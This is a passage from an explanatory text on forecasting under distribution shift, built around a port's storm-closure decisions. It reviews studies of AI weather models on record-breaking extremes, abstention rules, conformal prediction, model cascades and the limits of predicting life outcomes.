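**Base-rate shift**, or label shift, is a change in how often the event occurs, while cases with the event and cases without it each look the same as before. In an active season, for example, more storms may reach the port, but they look like those that reached it in earlier years.

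**Relation shift**, or concept shift, occurs when the chance of the event for a given input changes for reasons other than a new base rate. Suppose a weather centre upgrades its model, and the new version places storms 50 km further east than the old one. A predicted track that used to mean a near miss may now mean a direct strike.

### Correcting for a new base rate

If a model was trained on years when storms struck the port on 10% of occasions, and the port uses it in a season when they strike on 20%, the model's probabilities will be too low. The port can correct them without retraining the model.

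If *r* is the old base rate, Bayes' theorem gives the odds of a storm, *p*/(1 − *p*), for an input *x* as

odds = [P(*x* | storm) / P(*x* | no storm)] × *r*/(1 − *r*).

The ratio in square brackets measures how much more typical the input is of storms than of other occasions. A base-rate shift leaves this ratio unchanged, so only the last factor needs replacing. If the new base rate is *r*′, then

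new odds = old odds × [*r*′/(1 − *r*′)] / [*r*/(1 − *r*)].

In this example the correction multiplies the odds by 2.25, so a forecast of 4% becomes 8.6%, and the port should close. In a quiet season with a base rate of 2%, a forecast of 20% would fall to 4.4%, and the port should stay open. The correction is Platt scaling with *α* set to 1 and *β* calculated from the two base rates instead of from past forecasts.

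Developers often create a base-rate shift themselves. If an event is rare, they may train on equal numbers of cases with and without it, so that the model has enough examples of both. When the real base rate is 10%, the odds from such a model are nine times too high, and a raw forecast of 30% should be about 4.5%.

The port may not know the new base rate until the season is over, but it can estimate the rate from how often the model warns. If a model warns of 90% of storms and raises a false alarm on 40% of other occasions, the share of occasions with a warning is 0.9*r*′ + 0.4(1 − *r*′), which is 45% at the old base rate of 10%. If the share rises to 50%, the new base rate is 20%. This estimate assumes that only the base rate has changed. If a faulty gauge caused the extra warnings, the port would wrongly raise all its probabilities.

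### Why a changed relation needs new outcomes

No such calculation can correct a relation shift. Suppose two ports use the same model and receive the same inputs, so they get the same forecasts. When the model forecasts a 4% chance of a storm, storms still follow 4% of the time at one port, but something has changed at the other and they now follow 12% of the time. Until the outcomes arrive, the two ports have identical data, so no formula applied to the data can show which port has the problem.

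Outcomes near the threshold accumulate slowly. With one such forecast a week, collecting even 200 outcomes takes nearly four years. A weather centre that upgrades its model can avoid this wait by testing the new version on past storms, whose outcomes are known. A hospital that changes how it treats patients can't use past cases this way, because those patients received the old treatment.

Record-breaking weather is mainly an input shift, because the physics of the atmosphere stays the same when a record is broken. But a neural model only approximates that physics, and its approximation was fitted to weather within the old range. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how badly the approximation fails outside that range.

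### A model that never saw a strong cyclone

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation by retraining FourCastNet on global weather from 1979 to 2015 without any weather map in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed nearly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest classes. Because it also removed a quarter of the data, they trained a control version with the same number of maps removed but every strong cyclone kept. For two further versions, they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

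The test cases were 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The control version and a version trained on all the data forecast the cyclones' strengthening fairly well but underestimated it. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted the tracks about as well, but its storms stopped strengthening soon after their pressure fell to 988 hPa, and the pressure barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that the cyclone would weaken.

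For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost every run of the full and control versions reached Category 5 strength, about a day late. Every run of the version trained without strong cyclones stayed well short of it throughout the five-day forecast. A port using that version would have prepared for a much weaker hurricane, with no sign that the forecast was wrong. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem either, because all three versions were about equally accurate for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones.

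Training on strong cyclones in one ocean improved forecasts of strong cyclones in another. The versions that lacked strong cyclones in only one basin predicted that every Category 5 cyclone tested there would strengthen, and many of the predicted storms reached Category 5. In the western Pacific, the forecasts matched those of the full version for 3 of 13 cyclones. Storms outside the tropics helped much less. Many of them had pressures below 988 hPa and stayed in the training data throughout, but they get their energy differently from tropical cyclones. Training on a similar event elsewhere seems more useful than training on a different kind of storm with equally extreme pressure.

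An event that is unprecedented for a city can still resemble events in a global model's training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed papers, reports that GraphCast and AIFS forecast Dubai's 2024 rain up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. The researchers who studied the case attribute this success to similar events in other regions.

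Sun and colleagues tested only one model, an early one, and one type of extreme. They expect other neural weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they did not test this.

### The test on record-breaking weather

In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues instead used existing models and waited for real weather to leave the range of the training data. The published version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are deterministic.

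A record in this test is a value outside the range for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. The records come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which was also the neural models' training data. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. These figures count each grid cell and time separately, so one heatwave can produce many records. About one case in 1,100 was a heat record.

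Across all cases, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, with the largest advantage at short ones. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their size. The more an event exceeded the old record, the more the models underestimated it, as if their forecasts were capped near that record. The same pattern appeared in 2018. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected probabilistic neural models to have a similar problem because those models learn from the same historical data.

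### Why a perfect mean forecast fails this test

Developers usually train deterministic weather models to minimise squared error or something similar. If tomorrow's temperature has a mean of *μ* and a variance of *σ*², a forecast of *x* has an average squared error of

(*x* − *μ*)² + *σ*²,

which is smallest when *x* equals *μ*. A model trained in this way therefore learns to forecast the mean of the possible temperatures.

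Suppose the record is 40°C, and on certain days the temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. A forecast that predicts the mean perfectly is 38°C on all these days. The table shows how this forecast performs when a tester looks only at the days that broke the record.

| Days included | Share of all these days | Average temperature | Average underestimate |
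|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40°C | 16% | 41.1°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 41°C | 7% | 41.9°C | 3.9°C |
| Above 42°C | 2% | 42.7°C | 4.7°C |

The underestimate grows steadily with the margin, much as in Zhang and colleagues' results, although this forecaster has no difficulty with extrapolation. The forecast never exceeds the record, even though the record is broken on 16% of the days. Adding three degrees to every forecast would remove most of the error on record days, but the forecaster would then predict a record every day and be wrong 84% of the time. Scoring forecasts only on events that turned out to be extreme rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

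This effect can explain why the AI models' errors grew, but not why HRES did better. A single run of a physics-based model is more like a random draw from the possible temperatures than like their mean. Random draws would exceed 40°C as often as the real temperature does, so they would predict the right number of records. But on the days when the real temperature broke the record, the draws would still average 38°C, and their scatter would make their squared error larger than the mean forecast's (14.1 compared with 10.1).

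HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on the record days. It may have had better information about those days, forecast extremes too often, or benefited from the data used to evaluate it. Alternatively, the AI forecasts may have fallen short of the true mean, which would support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues discussed the forecaster's dilemma and ran two checks that avoid scoring only observed records. One compared the models' tradeoffs between misses and false alarms. The other used only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record. HRES did better in both.

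### Counting the false alarms

In October 2026, Zhang and three other statisticians published *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert et al., 2026), which tested HRES and three AI models on records in 2022, judging all four against the same data. When the statisticians scored only observed records, HRES again had the smallest errors. On a score that also penalises false alarms, HRES did worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. Neither score is neutral, because the first ignores false alarms and the second can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

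Their counts are easier to use in a decision. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the models gave the following results, averaged over lead times from one to ten days:

| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, which helps to explain its advantage when the evaluation counts only observed records. This does not explain its advantage for cold and wind, where HRES forecast about the right number of records.

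HRES correctly predicted 26 more heat records than Aurora but also gave 88 more false alarms. Under the net benefit formula, HRES is the better choice for a user whose threshold is below about 23%. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres would probably do better with HRES, because opening them unnecessarily does little harm compared with the deaths they might prevent. A factory that loses a day's production whenever it shuts for heat might do better with Aurora. Messori and colleagues describe a similar result for extreme temperature and wind, with HRES more valuable than AIFS where protection was cheap compared with the loss, and AIFS more valuable where it was expensive.

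Biegert and colleagues also split the score into parts, as one can with the Brier score, and found that the models had similar discrimination and that most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration. An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), recalibrated each deterministic model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at thresholds as high as the record. The forecasts seem to have contained useful information about records even when their values were too low. But the study recalibrated and tested the forecasts on the same cases, so its results show what a correction might achieve, not what a user would get on new cases.

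### Ensembles and heat records

Comparing ensembles avoids the problem of comparing a mean with a single run. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensemble forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. They tested an operational version of GenCast and Google's newer WeatherNext 2 against ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble and a version of that ensemble that they had statistically corrected using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

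| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Observed records divided by forecast records |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| IFS, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| IFS, uncorrected | 39–45% | 1.48 |

The ranges in the middle column cover lead times from half a day to five days, and the last column is for three days ahead. Heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as the uncorrected IFS ensemble implied, while the frequency implied by WeatherNext 2 was close to correct. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than any IFS ensemble member had forecast just 36 hours earlier. A user who relied on the raw count of members would have put the chance of such a high temperature at zero.

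The middle column covers only records that occurred, so a forecaster could score better on it by exaggerating. The corrected IFS ensemble did as well as WeatherNext 2 on this measure but forecast too many records. The neural models still did better on the Brier score, which does penalise false alarms. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected IFS's Brier score by 24%, GenCast by 21% and the corrected IFS by 14%.

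Wessel and colleagues judged these forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current atmospheric conditions from which ECMWF starts its forecasts. Against ERA5, the advantage was much less consistent, and the IFS predicted records better at some times of day. Only 317,268 heat records from 2022 appeared in both datasets, out of 622,799 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis.

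Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both datasets use their readings. At 5,778 stations, the neural ensembles again predicted records better than the IFS. But about half of the station records were above every neural member's forecast, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. A station can be hotter than the average of the grid cell around it, so a user at a particular site would need a local correction even with the better ensemble.

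Wessel and colleagues argue that earlier studies mistook the difference between a mean and a single run for a weakness of AI models. Their evidence is that HRES was above the IFS ensemble's mean in more than 80% of record cases. But a random ensemble member would be above the mean only about half the time, so being a single run does not explain all of HRES's advantage. HRES probably also had better information than a typical member or ran warmer.

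### Deeper records and different reference data

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) measured how far each record in 2022 exceeded the old one, because breaking a record by a tenth of a degree hardly tests extrapolation. They expressed this margin in units of the usual year-to-year variation in that month's extreme. They compared the IFS ensemble with four neural ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast. Their main score was a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond a chosen threshold but includes every case, so it penalises both misses and false alarms.

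For heat, the neural ensembles' advantage over the IFS grew as temperatures rose further above the old record. Two days ahead, they improved on the IFS by 18–34% at the record and by 55–62% at two units beyond it. However, only 28 cases reached two units beyond the record, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The IFS also forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that part of the growing advantage may reflect a mismatch between the IFS's typical temperatures and the ERA5 records, rather than better forecasts of extreme heat.

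At the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from cases in which no record fell. When a record did fall, the model's full distribution scored 3% worse than that of the IFS, and at two units beyond the record it scored 18% worse. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but these results don't show that the model gives better warning of the worst heat, which matters to anyone who fears a miss more than a false alarm. The evidence was stronger for extreme cold, because all four ensembles improved on the cases that went two units beyond the record.

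Results for wind, the port's main concern, were mixed. ArchesWeatherGen beat the IFS at every depth and lead time. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast beat the IFS at the old record, but ten days ahead they were almost 5% worse than the IFS at two units beyond the record. The small GenCast was worse than the IFS throughout.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the deterministic comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. They kept the forecasts and selected records the same and changed only the data used to measure the errors. The table gives the typical errors (root mean squares) of two-day forecasts for records identified in ERA5.

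| Forecast | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| Heat, GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |
| Wind, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat, which model is most accurate depends on the dataset treated as the truth. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. By that method, HRES would win here, with an error of 0.87°C compared with GraphCast's 1.42°C. Zhang and colleagues found HRES ahead when they judged it and the operational AI models against the same analysis, but that analysis comes from ECMWF's own physics-based system.

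For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records with every dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used, so the reference data can't explain all of Zhang and colleagues' results. Deterministic AI models may have a real weakness in forecasting record winds, but the cause could be their tendency to smooth out sharp peaks rather than a failure to extrapolate.

### What the record dispute leaves open

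AI models now appear able to forecast beyond local records sometimes, at least for heat. But all three studies from October 2026 are preprints, and they test the same year, 2022. Wessel and colleagues examined only temperature, which varies smoothly and provides many records. None of the three tested record rainfall or the strength of tropical cyclones. Messori and colleagues, who excluded preprints, still find that the published evidence favours physics-based models for record-breaking events, but only a handful of the 73 papers address such events directly. They say there are few independent tests of neural ensembles on extremes.

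The new results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, who removed strong cyclones in every region from the training data. A heat record in one city may resemble a heatwave in another region that the model learned from. Wessel and colleagues accept that neural models may have limits outside their training data, and suggest more experiments that remove extremes before training. Such an experiment on a current ensemble would show whether learning a full distribution helps a model predict an event with no close precedent anywhere.

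A port can still use a model for what it predicts well. Messori and colleagues find good agreement that neural models predict the tracks of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models, but tend to underestimate the storms' strength. Physics-based models remain the safer source for peak winds. The port might therefore use a neural ensemble to judge whether and when a hurricane will arrive, and a physics-based ensemble to judge whether its cranes can withstand the winds.

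### When a new machine cannot supply the failures

The problem is harder in nuclear fusion than in weather forecasting, where models can at least learn from extremes in other places. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, or plasma, away from its walls. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly escapes the magnetic fields, and its heat and electric current can damage the machine. Software that predicts disruptions can trigger a protective shutdown or an injection of material that cools the plasma. A false alarm wastes an experimental run, and a missed disruption may damage the wall.

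Existing tokamaks have had many disruptions that can be used to train a model. A larger machine stores more energy, so it can withstand few disruptions at full power, but without them its operators have little data from that machine for training or testing. They have to start with a model trained on other machines, which can involve all three kinds of shift. The new machine reaches different temperatures and currents, its operators try harder to avoid disruptions, and the same warning signs may leave a different amount of time to react.

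Only the change in base rate has a simple correction. Suppose 20% of runs on the old machine ended in a disruption, and operators expect 2% on the new one. The correction lowers a predicted 30% chance of disruption to 3.4%. But if the same signals mean something different on the new machine, the corrected figure will also be wrong, and the operators can't find out by how much without observing some disruptions.

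Testing the predictor also requires disruptions. Even if it misses none, the operators need 59 disruptions to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%, because 0.95ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 59. They can collect some of these at low power, where a disruption does less damage, and update the model as they raise the power. But each increase takes the plasma into conditions that the earlier tests did not cover, so a good record at low power is weaker evidence about high-power runs, where a miss would do the most damage.

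## Systems that abstain when they are unsure

A system that always answers will give a port a prediction even for a storm unlike any in its training data. A system that can abstain may instead decline to answer go or no-go and pass the case to a person, a slower but better model, or a default rule. This helps only if the system abstains on the right cases and the fallback can produce a better decision before the deadline.

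### When to refer a case

To design a machine that reads printed characters, Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the best decision rule. Under what researchers now call Chow's rule, a system abstains when even its better option has a higher expected loss than a referral.

For the port, only the costs that a better decision could avoid matter. Closing wastes *a* (2 million) if no storm comes, and staying open loses *b* (38 million) if one does. If a referral costs *c* and always leads to the right decision, the port should refer the case when *c* is less than both (1 − *p*) × *a* and *p* × *b*, which means when

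*c*/*b* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*a*.

If a specialist forecaster charges 0.2 million to study a storm, the port should refer every case with a probability between 0.5% and 90%. If both kinds of error cost 1 and referral costs *c*, the limits are *c* and 1 − *c*, as in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). Referral then never lowers the expected cost once *c* reaches a half.

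The band for the port is so wide because this specialist is never wrong. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, include the reviewer's mistakes. If the specialist errs at a rate *ε*, whether or not a storm is coming, a referral costs

*c* + *ε* × [*p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *a*].

With an error rate of 10%, the port should refer cases between 1.2% and 29%. At 40%, it should refer only those between 4.2% and 6.1%, and above about 45% it should never refer. As the error rate rises, cases near the 5% threshold are the last worth referring, because that is where the port's own best choice has its highest avoidable cost.

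*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the specialist can study only a few storms a week, the port could instead use a method from *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), which minimises cost while keeping the share of referrals below a fixed limit.

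### Error against the share of cases answered

Researchers usually judge an abstaining system by plotting its error rate on the cases it answers against its coverage, the share of all cases it answers. They vary coverage by changing how high the model's confidence must be for it to answer. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained an image network that was wrong on 7.1% of test images. When it answered only the 85% of images with the highest confidence scores, it was wrong on 2.1% of them.

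A network that is right 93% of the time could in principle answer 93% of cases without a mistake, by abstaining on the ones it would get wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real systems fall short of this. Recalibration hardly helps, because a correction that keeps the cases in the same order of confidence leaves the system answering the same ones. In their tests on photographs, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall largely unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most. The port still needs recalibration, because Chow's rule compares costs and so requires actual probabilities.

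The curve also counts all errors equally. Like plain accuracy, it can't show whether a system's mistakes are minor false alarms or harmful missed storms.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single forecast with a range, or with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the truth will be inside it. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. To get ranges for wind speed with 90% coverage (here meaning the share of ranges that contain the truth), the port would take these steps:

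1. Collect 99 past forecasts that played no part in training the model, along with the winds that followed.
2. Give each forecast a score, in this case the gap in knots between the forecast and the actual wind.
3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 8 knots.
4. Add and subtract 8 knots from every new forecast.

With a margin of 8 knots either side, a forecast of 22 knots becomes a range of 14 to 30. That is all below gale force (34 knots), so the port stays open. A forecast of 45 becomes 37 to 53, all above gale force, so the port closes. A forecast of 30 becomes 22 to 38, which includes gale force, so the system abstains.

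The method works if the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines this as meaning that reordering the cases would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with *n* past cases and an allowed error rate *α*, the limit is the (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)th smallest score, rounding up, and

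1 − *α* ≤ P(the range contains the truth) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1),

where the upper bound assumes no tied scores. The lower bound holds even for a terrible model, but that model's ranges will be too wide to be useful.

This probability is an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the port might have collected, but the port has only one. With 99 cases, the long-run coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%. With 1,000, it will usually be between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested this on images of colon tissue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. When they used only 10 calibration cases, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. When they used 200, none did.

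### Why coverage can be low near the threshold

The guarantee also averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose 80% of the port's forecasts are for calm weather, and a range of ±8 knots contains the actual wind speed 98% of the time in calm weather but only 58% of the time in stormy weather. Overall coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but the port makes nearly all its difficult decisions in stormy weather.

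No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input without further assumptions. But a port can calibrate separately for groups it can recognise in advance, such as forecasts above 25 knots. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops guarantees for cases that a selection rule picks out, which is closer to what the port needs. Both approaches need enough past cases of the right kind, and cases near the threshold accumulate slowly.

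When the output is a set of labels instead of a range, coverage is worst for rare events. Singh and colleagues describe how a system can achieve 90% coverage overall while covering 96% of the common class and under 1% of the rare one. For the port, the set would almost never include "storm" when a storm was coming. The remedy is to compute a separate limit for each class, which raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points in tests on 15 datasets, including card fraud and truck failures. Their system acts when the set contains one label and refers the case when it contains both or neither.

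Setting separate limits requires past examples of the rare class. The port needs at least nine past storms for 90% coverage of storms, and at least 99 for 99% coverage. With fewer, the limit is infinite and every set includes "storm", so the system can never clear the port to stay open. Even 90% coverage may not be enough, because up to a tenth of storms could arrive after the system predicted "no storm".

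### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

None of these methods checks whether a new storm resembles the old ones. One way to check is to measure how far the new input is from the training data, usually by comparing the values that a network computes just before its final layer. The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest training examples. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input is from the average of each class, allowing for how the values normally vary together. A storm with low pressure but light winds could therefore count as unusual even if neither value was unusual alone. Distance methods need the network's internal values and examples of familiar inputs, but not the outcome of the new case.

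Another way is to train several models separately and flag the inputs on which they disagree. This takes more computing, and the models can agree on a wrong prediction because their training data has the same gaps. Models trained on data without any strong cyclones might all predict that a hurricane will stay weak, much as every run of the retrained FourCastNet did for Hurricane Lee.

A port can use the conformal method to set the cutoff for either measure. If it flags inputs whose distance exceeds the 90th smallest distance among 99 familiar inputs, it will flag at most 10% of familiar inputs on average. But the method doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the port will catch.

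Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a model's uncertainty and an input's distance from the training examples are both the wrong things to measure. A storm on a familiar type of track may have an even chance of hitting the port, which makes the forecast uncertain. An input can also be far from the training examples and still come from the same distribution. They find that larger models and more training data do not remove the problem.

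Distance may also be a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. In Gogulapati's experiment, confidence separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for distance. Adding distance to two confidence measures lowered their combined AUC from 0.92 to 0.88. The experiment used a simple distance measure and only familiar images, so distance might still help detect unfamiliar ones.

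### Conformal prediction when conditions change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and each way of restoring the guarantee requires knowledge that the port may not have.

If the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and outcomes has not, the port can give more weight to past cases that resemble current conditions. To set the weights *w*, it has to know how much more common each kind of input has become. Weighting also reduces the effective number of cases to (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². If tropical storms go from 5% of cases to half, as in the earlier example, the 99 past cases count as only about 19, so the coverage from any one set of past cases becomes much less predictable.

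If conditions drift slowly, the port can give recent cases more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates show that the guaranteed coverage then falls by at most twice the weighted average distance between the old distributions and the current one, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average distance of 0.05 would lower a 90% guarantee to 80%. Nobody knows these distances exactly, so users have to guess how quickly old cases stop being relevant.

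Adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès, needs no estimate of the shift. It widens the next range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. For a 90% target, nine successes cancel out one miss. These adjustments keep long-run coverage close to the target, but the method needs each outcome soon after the prediction, and it widens the range only after the port has had a bad forecast. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for abstention by language models, similarly assumes that a batch of labelled cases may arrive after each change in conditions.

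*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains why some knowledge of the shift is needed. If the shift can be of any kind, a guarantee requires either assumptions about its structure or a system that doesn't always choose an action. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that ranges that stay valid under shift can also become too wide to use. A range of 10 to 60 knots may well contain the actual wind speed, but it is so wide that the port would have to abstain.

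### Tests of abstention under shift

Ordinary conformal prediction can fail badly at a new site. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models of chronic kidney disease, using prediction sets meant to include the true answer for 90% of patients. Four of the models met that target on patients from the dataset used for calibration. On a small sample from another hospital database, the sets included the true answer for only 21% to 25% of patients across all five models.

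When inputs differ from the training data, confidence also becomes a worse guide to which cases to refer. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on photographs with increasing levels of artificial corruption, and on detecting cancer in tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the photographs became more corrupted, the curve of accuracy against coverage fell further below the ideal. The gap also widened on the slides from the new hospital. They write that abstention "no longer isolates easy inputs". The ideal already allows for the network's lower accuracy on these images, so the wider gap means that its confidence scores also became worse at separating correct answers from mistakes.

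The same problem affects model cascades, in which a small, cheap model answers the easy cases and passes the rest to a larger one. A port might run a fast neural model and call on an expensive simulation only when the neural model was unsure. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a cascade of image networks that referred every image on which the small network's confidence was below 70%. On clean photographs in ten categories, the cascade was right 92% of the time, compared with 75% for an ordinary version of the small network and 94% for the large one. It failed in three ways when they degraded the images:

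- **Wrong referrals.** Noise reduced a score for the quality of referrals from 0.69 to 0.35, where 1 is ideal and 0 is random. The large network was still much more accurate than the small one under mild noise, but the cascade lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy that better referrals could have recovered.
- **No useful fallback.** On a harder task with 100 categories, severe noise reduced the accuracy of both networks to below 10%, so referring an image achieved almost nothing.
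- **Too few referrals.** When images degraded gradually over 30 frames, the share referred in the ten-category task fell from about 51% to between 34% and 39%. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%, yet the cascade's answers changed less often from frame to frame.

The third result is the most worrying for a port, because an operator who saw steady answers and few referrals would probably conclude that the system was coping well. The tests used small pictures and one pair of networks for each task, so the figures are weak evidence about weather models. But they show that an operator should investigate a fall in referrals during unusual conditions.

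### The deadline and the default

A sceptic could object that abstaining does not remove the need to decide by the deadline. If ships need twelve hours to clear the berths and the system abstains twelve hours before a storm, the port must still either close or stay open. Someone has to choose what the port does when the system abstains, and that default is itself a go or no-go decision.

Closing is the better default whenever storms follow more than 5% of abstentions, the same threshold the port uses for any other decision. Suppose the system abstains 100 times, nobody can review those cases in time, and storms follow 15 of them. Staying open every time would cost 600 million, while closing every time would cost 200 million. If the model's probabilities were still accurate for these cases, the port would do better to ignore the abstentions and apply its 5% threshold to each forecast.

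Organisations can easily choose the wrong default without noticing. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* describes systems that act automatically above, say, 95% confidence, send cases between 70% and 95% for further checks or human review, and use "conservative fallback actions" or extensive oversight below 70%. The conservative action for a launch is to hold the rocket, but for the port it is to close, which takes effort. If the software raises no alarm when it abstains, the port stays open. The 95% cutoff can also be wrong for a particular decision. A system that is 97% confident of "no storm" would act automatically, although a 3% risk is three times the threshold for moving the most exposed ships.

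The objection holds for cases that nobody can review in time, but abstention can still be valuable when a referral brings in new information before the deadline. If the specialist takes three hours and the ships take twelve, the system has to abstain at least fifteen hours ahead. The specialist also has to be available. One unusual storm could make the system abstain at every port along a coast on the same afternoon, and the ports the specialist couldn't get to would have to use their defaults.

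## Forecasts of social and political outcomes

A port may also have to divert ships because its dockers strike or a war makes the approach unsafe. People would be hard to predict even if small initial differences did not grow as they do in the atmosphere, because many causes of their behavior go unrecorded, few past cases are comparable, and people react to one another and to the forecast.

### What a large survey could not predict

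The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict individual lives from a rich dataset. Its organisers, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, published the results in 2020. The data came from a survey of children born in large US cities around 2000, with 12,942 variables on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine. Research teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and kept most of the rest hidden for the final scoring.

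The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for every family. The best of the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than when predicting the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. For a yes-or-no outcome such as eviction, R² is the fraction by which predictions lower the Brier score compared with always predicting the base rate. By that measure, the calibrated storm model that nearly halved the port's costs would score 0.28.

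Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They concluded that more data would reduce some of the error, because there were too few families to learn from. The rest came from causes that the survey had not measured or that arose after the child turned nine, and no algorithm could remove it.

Data on individual students can also add little to predictions. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) cites a Wisconsin study which argued that individual predictions of who would graduate from high school did no better than predictions for whole schools.

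### When one person's outcome depends on the others

Dong and colleagues identify a further difficulty, which arises even if every cause is recorded. When a school has only 100 places, a student's chances depend on who else applies. A model trained on last year's decisions therefore also reflects how strong last year's applicants were, though nothing indicates this.

How much this matters depends on how the school chooses. If it ranks everyone by grades, a strong new applicant always displaces the same borderline student. If it gives half its places to the applicants with the best English scores and half to those with the best maths scores, the new applicant could displace either of two students. Under some rules, one new applicant can change several decisions. Suppose a music school wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but is short of cellists, so it fills the spare places with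 bassists. If one more cellist applies, the school could admit that cellist and one more violinist in place of two bassists.

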